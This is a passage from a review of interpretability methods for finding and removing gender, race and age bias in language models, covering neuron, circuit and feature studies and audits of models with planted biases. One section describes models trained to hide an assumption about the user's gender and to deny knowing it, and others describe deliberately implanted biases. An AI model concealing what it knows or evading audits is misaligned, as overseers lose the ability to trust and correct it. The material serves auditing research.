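### A change of priorities

Some of the laboratories that developed these tools have since changed their goals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team used to aim at a full understanding of models by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers need ways to monitor activations soon. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn toward practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for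 Interpretability* in December 2025.

Neither change reflects a judgment about bias research specifically, and researchers still use sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a new variant that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. But these teams are no longer mainly working toward a complete list of a model's features from which an auditor could pick out the stereotypes.

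One alternative is to translate an activation directly into a written description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to write the description and another to rebuild the activation from it. The descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. In a bias audit, this would be evidence only that the model encodes these attributes.

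A more basic objection is that sparse autoencoders may solve a problem that models don't have. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that they can study a model's own neurons without first training a second network to separate the concepts.

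## Neurons and circuits linked to bias

Cammarata argues that single neurons are easier to understand than researchers used to think. If so, a model's own parts are a natural place to look for bias. These parts include neurons, attention heads and the connections between components. A *circuit* is a set of these parts that together produce a given behaviour. Researchers can edit these parts just as they edit directions and features.

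### Causal mediation analysis

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) measures how neurons and attention heads contribute to gender bias in GPT-2, a family of small models that OpenAI released in 2019. The method comes from statistics. Suppose a drug helps patients but also gives them headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is a *mediator*, and *causal mediation analysis* separates the drug's effect through the aspirin from the rest of its effect. In GPT-2, a change to the text takes the place of the drug, and a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin.

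The outcome is a ratio of two probabilities. For the prompt "The nurse said that", it is

y = P(he) ÷ P(she)

GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y = 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so y = 13.1. The *total effect* of changing "nurse" to "man" is the relative change in y:

total effect = 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1 = 92.6

Two further runs show how much of this passes through a particular neuron:

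- **Direct effect:** change "nurse" to "man", but hold the neuron at the value it had for "nurse".
- **Indirect effect:** keep "nurse", but give the neuron the value it has for "man".

Suppose the ratio is 13.0 in the direct run and 0.21 in the indirect run (both numbers are invented). The direct effect is then 13.0/0.14 − 1 = 91.9, and the indirect effect is 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. This neuron would carry only a small part of the effect. In GPT-2 the two effects roughly added up to the total, which is surprising for a nonlinear model.

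Vig and colleagues found an average total effect of 112 for the small version of GPT-2 over 2,873 sentences about 169 professions. The average for an untrained copy was 0.12, so the effect comes from training. The effect also correlated with how strongly people associate each profession with one gender, at 0.35 to 0.45.

The attention-head experiments used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies the farmer. Changing 10 of the small model's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. One of the most important heads attended to the person who fits the stereotype, and another attended to the one who doesn't.

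The conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, found that changing 4% of neurons matched the effect of changing all of them. "Neuron" here means one number in the activation at the profession word, rather than a number inside a feed-forward block. Most of the important neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. This result is less striking because changing all the embedding numbers at that position replaces "nurse" with "man", and those numbers make up one layer in 13, or about 8% of the neurons, in the small model.

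A large effect can also occur without a large bias. GPT-2 should write "he" after "The man said that". If it had no stereotype about nurses, y would be 1 for "nurse", but the total effect would still be 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1. An indirect effect shows that the model uses a component to carry gender to the pronoun, but some of that use is correct grammar.

### Neurons that promote race words

*Tracing the Latent Threads*, the study whose race probe pointed to words about Russia, starts from a direction and looks for the neurons that write along it. In a feed-forward block, each neuron has an activation a, which changes with the text, and a fixed output vector v. The block adds up the contributions of all its neurons:

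feed-forward output = Σ a × v

The researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a linear probe with several classes on final-layer activations. It learns one direction w for each racial group.
2. They calculated the cosine between w and the output vector v of every neuron in the last four layers, and took the 20 neurons with the highest values.
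3. They examined each neuron with the *logit lens* and kept it only if its top words clearly matched the group.

In its last step, a language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation with that token's vector. The logit lens does the same with any other vector, which shows which tokens that vector would promote. For example, if a neuron's output vector is (2, 1) and the token vectors are (3, 1) for "Asian", (1, 2) for "Russian" and (−1, 1) for "table", the scores are 7, 4 and −1, so the neuron mainly promotes "Asian".

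In the real models, the method found some fairly specific neurons. One neuron in Llama promotes Chinese surnames such as "Huang" and "Wang". In all three models, the direction for Native Americans led to neurons that promote words such as "colonial". But the lens output is not always readable. The top 20 tokens for Qwen's "Black" direction, which came from a dataset of statements about minority groups, were mostly code fragments and unrelated words.

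The researchers then asked the models to guess patients' race from sentences in clinical notes that mention only a language or country. The options were White, Black or African American, and Asian. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers multiplied positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, which makes every chosen neuron push strongly against its usual words. These are the results for neurons found from explicit mentions of race:

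| Model | Main error | Share of all errors | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | White patient classified as Asian | 27 of 36 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | White patient classified as Black | 16 of 21 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | White patient classified as Asian | 395 of 413 | about 80% |

The last column covers only patients whom the model had misclassified. The edit removed the original wrong label in every case, though the model then gave some patients a different wrong label. Editing neurons found from indirect mentions, such as languages, removed only part of the original error. Stronger edits caused new problems, and with a factor of 20, Qwen failed to give a valid answer 63% of the time. The paper concludes that a small set of neurons can't fully explain or control the bias.

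Even the successful edits are weak evidence of what caused the errors. A neuron in the last few layers that promotes "Asian" acts almost directly on the answer, so forcing its activation negative will suppress that word regardless of why the model chose it. In Llama, these neurons already had negative activations on average (−0.59 for White patients classified as Asian), so they were working against the wrong answer before the edit, and the edit only strengthened that effect. A fair test would also include Asian patients whom the model had classified correctly, since the edit might remove their correct label too.

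The task mostly tests encoding, since Llama has to identify the patient's race. A wrong answer may be a mistake about geography, such as classifying Russia as part of Asia. The experiment does not show how these neurons would affect a diagnosis.

### Neurons that respond to counterfactual pairs

Instead of starting from a probe, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, compared neurons' activations directly. They wrote 70 counterfactual pairs in English and 100 in Spanish, covering age, gender, race, religion and physical appearance. One pair is "The old neighbor knocked on the door. The resident decided" and the same text with "young". For each neuron in the feed-forward blocks, they calculated

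score = average over pairs of |mean activation for version 1 − mean activation for version 2|

The models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Salamandra 2B, a Spanish-focused model. In every model, language and category, the average score was highest in the last layer. This may partly reflect the scale of the activations, because the score does not adjust for how much a neuron's activation normally varies. Gender produced the weakest signal and shared the fewest neurons with other categories.

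Next, they permanently set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and ran BBQ again. These are some of the bias scores, in percent (a negative score leans against the stereotype):

| Model | Neurons set to zero | BBQ questions | Ambiguous | Disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 5 for age | All | 1.70 → 1.89 | 1.75 → 1.59 |
| Llama 1B | 20 for age | All | 1.70 → 1.35 | 1.75 → 1.84 |
| Llama 1B | 5 for race | All | 1.70 → 1.97 | 1.75 → 2.05 |
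| Llama 1B | 20 for race | All | 1.70 → 1.59 | 1.75 → 2.01 |
| Llama 1B | 5 for religion | Religion | 5.33 → 3.67 | 3.74 → 4.63 |
| Llama 1B | 40 for religion | Religion | 5.33 → 6.67 | 3.74 → 6.62 |
| Llama 3B | 20 for religion | Religion | 6.00 → 1.50 | 3.84 → −1.67 |

Bias went up in some runs and down in others, and removing more neurons could reverse the effect. The models' text changed just as unpredictably. With the same five race neurons removed, Llama 1B no longer wrote about a police officer threatening to shoot a Black man, but it did write that neighbours started to hate a Latino family.

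Martra and colleagues explain this by the absolute value in their score, which measures how much a neuron responds but not in which direction. Suppose three neurons affect how likely a model is to call someone forgetful. The numbers are invented:

| Neuron | Activation for "old" | Activation for "young" | Score | Push toward "forgetful" per unit | Contribution to the age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
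| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

All three neurons have the same score, and together they produce a gap of 0.3 against older people. Removing A reverses the gap to −0.7, while removing B widens it to 0.8. A list of high-scoring neurons will usually include some that increase the gap and some that reduce it, so the result of removing them all depends on which kind has the larger combined effect.

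Martra and colleagues want to solve this with new prompt pairs for which they know in advance which prompt produces the biased answer, so that they can keep the sign of the difference. This would distinguish neuron A from B but not from C, because A and C are both more active for "old" but push the answer in opposite directions. To distinguish those two, the score also has to include each neuron's effect on the answer.

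Chance may also explain some of the pattern. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so the fall from 6.00% to 1.50% in Llama 3B is a net change of 27 answers, which about 14 switches from one person to the other would produce. If a model picked at random between the two people in 550 of these questions, its score would have a standard deviation of √550/600, or 3.9 percentage points. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after the edit is more precise than this, but how much more depends on the total number of answers that changed, which the paper does not report. The paper also has no control that edits random neurons. The edits might therefore be disturbing a mechanism that regulates bias, as Martra and colleagues believe, or just changing uncertain answers in no consistent direction.

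The paper's other main result is that the edited models kept an average of 99.49% of their general ability across five tests in four runs on Llama 1B, with individual results from 97.93% to 101.34%. In the abstract, Martra and colleagues attribute this to removing "at most 40 neurons", but they removed 5 or 20 in those four runs and did not test general ability after removing 40.

### Attribution that keeps the sign

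In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) choose neurons by their effect on a bias measure and keep only those that increase it. They measure this effect with integrated gradients, which Shan and Mueller applied to sparse autoencoder features. Their "neurons" are the inputs to the model's last step, which scores the tokens.

One version of the method asks the model to complete sentences like "The gender of this sensitive person is". It measures how evenly the model divides its probability among the groups, using the *entropy*

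H = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

An even split between two groups gives H = 0.69, and a 90–10 split gives H = 0.33. The bias measure is 1/H, which rises from 1.4 to 3.1 as the answer becomes more one-sided. The method ranks neurons by how much they raise 1/H and fixes the top ones at a constant value. A *backward* version gives the model the group and looks for neurons that make its choice of words, such as "nurturing", differ between groups.

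These are the results for gender in Llama 3.1 8B, along with those for a prompt that simply tells the model to be fair:

| Method | StereoSet, prefers stereotype | BBQ ambiguous, correct | BBQ disambiguated, correct | WinoBias, stereotyped pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 77.3% | 69.1% | 84.6% | 62.6% |
| Forward attribution | 68.8% | 73.6% | 83.1% | 52.5% |
| Backward attribution | 69.8% | 70.7% | 84.9% | 50.5% |
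| Fairness prompt | 81.9% | 87.9% | 79.4% | 58.1% |

The ideal score on StereoSet and WinoBias is 50%. On StereoSet, both versions also reduced bias for nationality, profession and religion, whereas the edits by Martra and colleagues had no consistent effect on bias. Lin and colleagues repeated the forward edit with 50 random sets of neurons per attribute, and found that editing their chosen neurons reduced bias more. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the better results to the sign alone, but a signed method seems the better choice.

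The prompt did much better on ambiguous BBQ questions about gender but lost some accuracy when the context gave the answer. Editing the last step changes the model's output without showing where in the model the association arose. It might also make "he" and "she" equally likely everywhere, even where the text settles the choice. Vig and colleagues' prompt "The man said that" would be an easy check, since an unbiased model should still prefer "he" after it. Lin and colleagues did not study race or age.

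### Whether one neuron has one meaning

All these edits depend on the neuron being a sensible unit to change. If a neuron that responds to "elderly" also helps with French grammar, removing it will damage the model's handling of both. Ferrando and colleagues describe such mixtures as common, but recent findings are more encouraging. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are treated separately. Anthropic researchers report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

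Cammarata's condition about positive and negative activations matters for the bias studies. If a neuron has one effect when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, setting it to zero removes both. Forcing it to be strongly negative, as in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, removes the positive effect but may produce the negative one at several times its normal strength. Martra and colleagues average a neuron's activation over the whole prompt before comparing the two versions, so positive and negative values can cancel out.

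A neuron with a clear meaning may still have little influence on its own. In Llama 1B, the top neuron for religion scored 32% higher than the next one, but removing it changed the overall BBQ scores by about a tenth of a percentage point and left five of nine sample texts unchanged. A model could have a clear neuron for Chinese surnames while its treatment of people with those surnames depends on thousands of other neurons.

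### Connections behind "us versus them"

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, studied connections between components, not individual neurons. Each connection, which they call an *edge*, carries the output of one attention head or feed-forward block to a later one. They counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small and 542,257 each in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

Their subject is "us versus them" bias, a tendency to write more positively about "we" than about "they". A typical prompt is "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". The 165 identities include women, Black Americans and elderly people, but also smokers and Yankees fans, so the results are not specific to gender, race or age. The measure adds up the probabilities of happy and unhappy words among the model's top predictions for the next word:

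L = P(happy words) − P(unhappy words)

To test an edge, one can *patch* it, which means replacing what it carries with what it would carry for a corrupted prompt. Here the corrupted prompt has "abc" in place of "liberals". If L changes, the edge matters. Patching half a million edges one at a time would take too long, so *edge attribution patching* estimates the change from slopes:

score = |slope of L at the receiver · (sender's output for the original prompt − sender's output for the corrupted prompt)|

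Suppose the sender's output is (2, 1) for the original prompt and (1, 3) for the corrupted one, and the slopes are 0.1 and 0.2. The difference is (1, −2), so the estimated effect is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.3. The score is the absolute value, 0.3. Like Martra and colleagues' score, it omits the sign, so the highest-scoring edges may include some that raise L and some that lower it.

The highest-scoring edges were mostly in the middle and late layers. Prama and colleagues take this as evidence that a small part of the model produces the bias, but their own test of a small circuit does not support this well. When they kept only the top 30 edges for "we" prompts and removed the rest, L differed from the full model's value by 61% to 86%.

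The list of important edges also changed with further training. The researchers compared the top 300 edges before and after training on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its edges for "we" prompts, Llama 3 kept about half, and Llama 2 kept only 2%. After training meant to reduce the bias, GPT-2 Small kept 98% of these edges and Llama 3 kept none. An auditor therefore can't assume that a list of edges from one version of a model will apply to the next.

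It is less clear that the mechanism itself changed. In the Llama models, 300 edges are only 0.06% of the total, and small changes in score could push many of them off the list. Comparing two lists from the same model, each based on half of the prompts, would show how much of the change in the list is noise.

Another problem is that Prama and colleagues traced the edges with L, which measures how positive the next word is under one framing rather than the gap between two groups. In all four models, L was higher for "they" prompts than for "we" prompts (0.267 against 0.233 in Llama 3), so by this measure the models were slightly more positive about the other group. The expected bias did appear when the models wrote 30 tokens, with average scores in Llama 3 of 0.222 for "we" and 0.165 for "they".

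### Can bias be separated from general ability?

Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits. Prama and colleagues conclude that the two are entangled, because patching the important edges badly damaged their models. The experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Martra and colleagues | Prama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Salamandra 2B | GPT-2 Small and Large, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B |
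| Component | A single neuron | The output of a whole head or feed-forward block, as it reaches one later component |
| Amount changed in ability tests | 5 or 20 neurons, at most 0.015% | 1% to 10% of edges, so at least 5,400 in the Llama models |
| Change | Set to zero | Replaced with values from a corrupted prompt |
| Bias measure | BBQ answers | Happy and unhappy next words |
| Random control | No | Yes |

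The results could disagree simply because the interventions changed different amounts of the model. A model with 131,072 feed-forward neurons would probably keep nearly all of its ability after losing almost any 20 of them, so keeping 99.49% does not show that these 20 are special. A model may well break if thousands of its connections carry information from the wrong prompt, whether or not those connections are related to bias.

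Prama and colleagues' random control bears this out. They compared the top-scoring edges with an equal number of random edges, chosen from highly active ones. These are the changes after patching 1% of edges, with the top-scoring edges first and the random ones second:

| Model | Bias score | HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −3.2% / −1.6% | −7.0% / −5.5% | +440 / +1.6 million |
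| GPT-2 Large | −14.8% / −5.7% | −23.7% / −29.0% | +2,020 / +1.5 million |
| Llama 2 7B | −26.4% / −6.3% | −64.2% / −65.6% | +6,256 / +8,023 |
| Llama 3 8B | −35.6% / −9.9% | −54.0% / −50.4% | +101,349 / +303,301 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A model that chose at random from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would have a perplexity of 128,256, so the patched Llama 3 could barely predict text. But patching random edges damaged the model about as much as patching the top-scoring ones, and damaged it more on WikiText. Prama and colleagues had planned to infer entanglement if the damage was large relative to the random control, and their results do not meet that standard.

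If anything, the table is weak evidence for separation. For similar damage, patching the top-scoring edges lowered the bias score two to four times as much as patching random ones. In Llama 3, patching 10% of edges lowered the score no further than patching 1%, so the edges that help are within the first 1%. Patching 0.01% or 0.1% might have kept most of the effect with far less damage. Given what L measures, the reduction could still come from blander wording rather than fairer treatment.

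Lin and colleagues come closest to a proper test because they combine signed selection with random controls. On StereoSet, their forward edit lowered the gender bias of Llama 3.1 8B, and the model still preferred a meaningful word to an unrelated one every time. This is an easy test of ability, since the unrelated word for "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" is "fish". A better experiment would remove 10, 100 and then 1,000 neurons from one model, chosen by signed attribution for gender, race or age, and compare them with equally active random neurons on both BBQ and harder tests of ability. If removing the chosen neurons reduced bias well before ability began to fall, and removing the random ones did not, bias could be separated from ability in that model.

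## Tests on models with a known, planted bias

Even with random controls, Lin and colleagues could not tell how many important neurons they had missed, because nobody has a complete list of the neurons responsible for gender bias in Llama 3.1. If a search finds nothing, the model may be unbiased or the method may have failed.

One way around this is to train a bias into a model on purpose and then check whether a method finds it. Suppose researchers plant a gender bias in 50 models, leave 50 others alone, and give all 100 to an auditor who doesn't know which are which. If the auditor reports a gender bias in 40 of the first group and 15 of the second, the recovery rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 30%. Without the second group, an auditor who always reported a gender bias would get a perfect score. (Some of the 15 may not be false alarms, since an unaltered model can have a gender bias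 of its own.)

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their output-only search this way by telling Gemma to apply 40 secret biases. The studies below run similar tests on internal methods.

### Bias in Bios

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for occupation and gender. They planted the bias through their choice of training data:

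1. They took only male professors and female nurses, ran the biographies through Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained a linear classifier on its activations to tell the professions apart. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this set, so the classifier can rely on either.
2. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature affected the classifier's accuracy. This gave a list of 67 features.
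3. They read the texts that activate each feature and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women.
4. They set the 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

They call this method SHIFT, or feature trimming. In an optional last step, they trained the classifier again on the biased set with the features still switched off. These are the accuracies on the balanced set:

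| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Feature trimming | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Feature trimming, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
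| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column counts "professor" as a guess of "man" and "nurse" as a guess of "woman", so a classifier that ignores gender scores about 50%. The concept bottleneck is a rival method that gives the classifier only each text's similarity to a list of concepts.

The first two columns also show how the classifier treats people whose gender doesn't fit the training pattern. If a is its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b is its accuracy on female professors and male nurses, then

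profession accuracy = (a + b) ÷ 2

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − b) ÷ 2

The original classifier correctly classified 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses. Trimming changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%, and retraining raised them to 95.1% and 91.1%.

Trimming does not need balanced data, and choosing features by reading about them worked at least as well as choosing them with such data. Marks and colleagues also tried trimming neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

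This experiment is a better test of removing a bias than of detecting one. The people who judged the features had also built the biased training set, so they knew gender was the problem. The planted bias is also in the classifier, while Pythia is unchanged. The experiment shows that removing the features that encode gender stops a classifier from using it. It doesn't show whether the method would find a stereotype that Pythia had learned from its own training text.

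Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure and extended it to Gemma 2 2B and to Amazon reviews. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human judge, although it sometimes rated relevant features as unrelated. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

score = (accuracy after the edit − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

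For the feature trimming in the table, this is (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, compared with 0.44 for the neurons. *SAEBench* (2025) turned this into a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders. It uses a probe trained on the unwanted attribute, such as gender, to pick features. It therefore measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates gender from profession, but doesn't test whether anyone could discover the bias.

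### Would deleting pronouns do as well?

A critical post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that the task is too easy. Ten of the 55 features come from the embedding, before the first layer, so they can only respond to individual tokens, such as "she". The post compares removing different sets of features with deleting pronouns and titles like "Mrs" from the biographies and training on what is left:

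| Change | Layer the classifier reads | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all 55 features | 4 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Remove only the 10 embedding features | 4 | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Remove only the other 45 features | 4 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words | 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Delete gendered words | 4 | 86.5% | not given |

Ten single-token features accounted for most of the effect, and someone could match the best result with a list of pronouns instead of an autoencoder. On a different model, a classifier that read only the averaged token vectors reached 92.7% after the same deletion.

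The comparison is a little less one-sided at layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used. Word deletion reached 86.5% there, and trimming followed by retraining reached 93.1%. Someone with only biased data might not have known that layer 1 would work better, because both professions look easy to classify in that data.

A commenter on the post accepted its main point and agreed that the experiment shows that removing the features stops the classifier from relearning gender, which might not have worked. But the commenter said it doesn't show that trimming beats simpler methods, and that trimming may just be a more complicated way of deleting words. The commenter saw only "very weak evidence" that trimming would work where word deletion fails, and suggested trying both on the Amazon reviews.

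The commenter also pointed out that word deletion requires knowing about the unwanted cue in advance, whereas a list of features might reveal one that nobody had suspected. This would be the main reason to use an autoencoder to detect bias. Testing this advantage would require judges who don't know which cue the researchers planted.

### A stereotype in a single new token

In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) planted stereotypes in a language model by adding a new token to its vocabulary and training only that token's vectors. They trained the vectors on 500 short paragraphs that an OpenAI model wrote about an unnamed country whose people are, for example, always late.

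They then looked for attention heads that carry the stereotype. For a question about people from the invented country, they calculated

head score = head's contribution to the logit of the biased answer − its contribution to the logit of the neutral answer

If a head adds 1.2 to "aggressive" and 0.3 to "friendly", its score is 0.9. Finally, the researchers set the highest-scoring heads to zero and asked the model about real countries. Another language model rated how stereotyped the answers were, from 0 to 3.

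To see whether planting helped, they ran the same search without the new token. About half of the top heads were the same. They then removed 12 heads that only one of the searches had found, or the same number of random heads. Averaged over five open models, the ratings were:

| Heads removed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1.18 |
| Random heads | 1.03 |
| Found only without planting | 0.91 |
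| Found only with planting | 0.87 |

The heads from the planted search gave the largest reduction, but it was only about 0.05 points larger than the ordinary search's, and random heads achieved nearly half of it. In a second, more convincing experiment, Islam and colleagues copied the activations of 30 heads from runs with the planted token into ordinary runs of Llama 3.2 3B. The rating rose from 1.34 to 1.82, compared with 2.00 for the planted token itself.

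BiasGym can't provide a recovery rate because its training changed the token but none of the heads, so there is no list of planted heads to compare with the search results. Most of the experiments concern nationality, but the researchers also applied the whole method to gender and race using StereoSet. Removing heads lowered Llama 3 8B's preference for stereotyped sentences from 75.3% to 53.2% for gender and from 65.2% to 51.8% for race, where 50% is ideal. They did not test age.

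### A model that hides the user's gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained some versions of Gemma 2 9B to treat every user as a woman and others to treat every user as a man. Both kinds were also trained to deny knowing the user's gender. The training data had 500 questions on topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited one gender. The researchers then used a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, as an auditor to guess which gender each trained model assumed.

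The auditor received different kinds of help:

- **Internal methods:** the words that the logit lens found in a middle layer, or the most distinctive sparse autoencoder features.
- **Output-only methods:** the model's continuation of a reply that already began with words like "My secret is:", or its continuation of a message written from the user's side.

When the model was asked directly for its secret, the internal methods improved the auditor's guesses, but the two output-only methods did better, with success rates above 90%. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of the secret.

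The auditor also received the same internal information from the original Gemma, which had not been trained to hold the assumption. This did not help, so the useful signal came from the planted assumption and not from associations Gemma already had. But the auditor was always asked to choose between two genders. An auditor of an ordinary model would first have to think of checking for gender, and would need to be able to answer "neither".

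This model also differs from one with an ordinary gender bias because it doesn't infer anything from a user's name or writing, and gender was always relevant to its training questions. The test involves finding a hidden assumption, which an unfair model may not have.

### Gender, age and race biases in medical answers

The most direct test is by Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*. (A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have some fault.) They planted three biases in separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice medical questions:

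- **Gender:** the model diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis if the patient is a woman.
- **Age:** it chooses aggressive treatment if the patient is 19, 23 or 28.
- **Race:** it chooses a low dose or mild medication if the patient is Asian.

Training also included questions about patients outside the target group, paired with the medically correct answer, so that the model would learn to base its answer on the group. For age and race, a model counted as successfully biased if it gave the biased answer to at least 60% of questions about the target group and at most 30% of the others. The limits for gender were 75% and 5%. Of 603 attempts, 163 met these limits.

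Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, audited each model with a planted bias. The auditor started with ten of the model's answers, three of which showed the bias, and could then write its own test cases. The researchers made the biased answers correct about as often as the others, so looking for mistakes would not reveal the pattern. A judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

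The auditor did best on race and worst on age when it had only the model's outputs. The researchers then gave it one of three internal tools: sparse autoencoder features, steering toward honesty, or the *Jacobian lens*, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. All three improved the race scores, but honesty steering lowered the age score by 0.21 points.

Two audits show how this can happen. In one race audit, the Jacobian lens displayed "Asians", "ethnicity" and "minimal", and the score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. In one age audit, steering made the model mention lithium, a drug that was not in the question. The auditor pursued a false theory about bipolar disorder and never tested age, and the score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

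Race may have been easy to find because the models often mentioned it. When Wang and colleagues asked for reasoning, the models cited the planted cue in 79% of biased answers for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age. The figure for race is unusual, since models rarely mentioned race in the hiring and clinical studies. Race may also have stood out more than age because exam questions rarely state a patient's race and the researchers had to add it.

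All 163 models had a planted bias, so the study measures how well the auditor recovers a bias but not how often it would report one in a clean model, even though "clean" was an allowed answer. The auditor used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns in the output-only audits, and one that used more of them might have needed the internal tools less.

### How closely planted biases resemble natural ones

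Planted biases are usually much larger than natural ones, so a method could pass these tests and still miss a bias of ordinary size. The criteria above require a gap of at least 30 percentage points for age and race and 70 for gender, whereas the natural hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found were at most 12 points. In Bias in Bios, gender predicted every training label.

Training on a narrow topic can also leave unusual traces in a model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem with another of their models, which hid a secret word. In an earlier draft, internal methods worked unrealistically well on that model. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

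Adding unrelated data is not a reliable fix, though. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. They used several training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Mixing in unrelated data made some habits harder to find and others easier.

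How often the researchers found the planted habit depended heavily on the training method. One of their tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right habit in 41.1% of attempts on directly trained models, 16.3% on models that had learned the habit from another model's answers, and 10.8% when the habit was built into a normal stage of training, which is more realistic. The researchers expect habits from earlier stages to be even harder to find. Many demographic associations probably come from the earliest stage, when the model learns from ordinary text.

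These figures also depend on comparing each model with a version from before it learned the habit. Szablewski and colleagues generally got worse results without that comparison, and when a model learns a bias from ordinary text, it has no earlier unbiased version to compare with.

More realistic training does not always make a bias harder to find. Wang and colleagues moved their models part of the way back toward the original by averaging the weights:

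new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × biased weights

In one model with the age bias, q = 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before and restored some of the medical accuracy lost in training. Among models with a race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For gender, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their general conversational ability (−0.40). No simple correction would therefore turn a recovery rate for planted biases into one for natural biases, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise calls it unclear whether the benefits of internal tools carry over to behaviour that was not planted.

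A failure to find a planted bias is easier to interpret than a success. If an auditor with a given tool can't find a planted age bias that changes 30 answers in 100, then finding nothing with that tool in an ordinary model is very weak evidence that the model treats people of different ages alike.

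## How the evidence differs for gender, race and age

Most methods for finding a direction compare two groups using texts that are otherwise identical. Such texts are easy to write for gender because English has many matched pairs such as "he" and "she", but it has few for race. "Black" and "white" are also colours, which complicated the word tests of Sun and colleagues, and "Hispanic" has no natural opposite. Age has "young" and "old", but people's ages don't fall into two groups.

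### Race directions from names

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, used first names instead of word pairs. They tried this on gender first, where they could check the result against the direction from word pairs. From an embedding trained on Wikipedia, they took ten common female names and ten common male names, excluding names with another meaning, such as "Hope". They took the difference between the two sets' means as the gender direction, so no name needed an opposite as "he" has "she". This direction had a cosine of 0.81 with the one from word pairs, which is close for a space with 300 dimensions, though the two are still 36 degrees apart.

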